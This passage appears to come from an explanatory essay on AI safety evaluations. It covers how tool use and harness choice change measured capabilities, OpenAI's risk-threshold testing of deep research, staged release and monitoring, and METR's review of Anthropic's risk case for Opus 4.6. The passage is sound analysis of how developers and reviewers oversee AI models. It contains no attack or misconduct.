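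The argument about AI research doesn't depend on wide adoption, though, because an AI company can speed up its own work with agents that no bank or hospital uses. So slow adoption, while a good objection to forecasts of rapid economic change, is a weak objection to forecasts of faster AI research.

### Underrated models in safety tests

Overlooking a tool gain may shift a forecast date by a few months, but in a safety test it can lead to the wrong risk rating. Under the rules OpenAI applied to deep research, it could release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards "medium" or lower. It rated deep research medium, but several biology tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have meant a "high" rating. When a model is that close to a threshold, even a modest gain from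 a better tool could change its rating.

Testing a model without tools can greatly underestimate its abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 slightly beat human experts on the biology figures when it had a cropping tool, but scored far below them without it.

OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what the model might do. More prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, new kinds of interaction or a different harness could bring out abilities that the tests missed. To get closer to the model's full abilities, OpenAI tested deep research with and without browsing, adapted the harness to different kinds of task, and included a research version without the final safety training. It also repeated the tests during development as well as running them before launch.

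Leaked answers need different treatment in a safety test. OpenAI removed them from the hacking contests to estimate the model's real skill, but to judge the risk it also considered its most generous estimate, which included them. Even that inflated score was below the threshold for high risk, so leaks could not have hidden a dangerous result. The score could still be too low if a better harness would have raised it.

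Somebody may build a better harness after a model is released. OpenAI handles this by releasing models in stages and monitoring how people use them, which works for a model that runs on the company's own servers. Developers of downloadable models can't monitor or recall the copies, so they would need to leave a wider safety margin before release.

Outside reviewers now check some of these judgements. In May 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and there were no public reports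 that the model had automated a key field. It recommended larger surveys and measures that give earlier warning, since some of the evidence that persuaded it had appeared only after the model's release.
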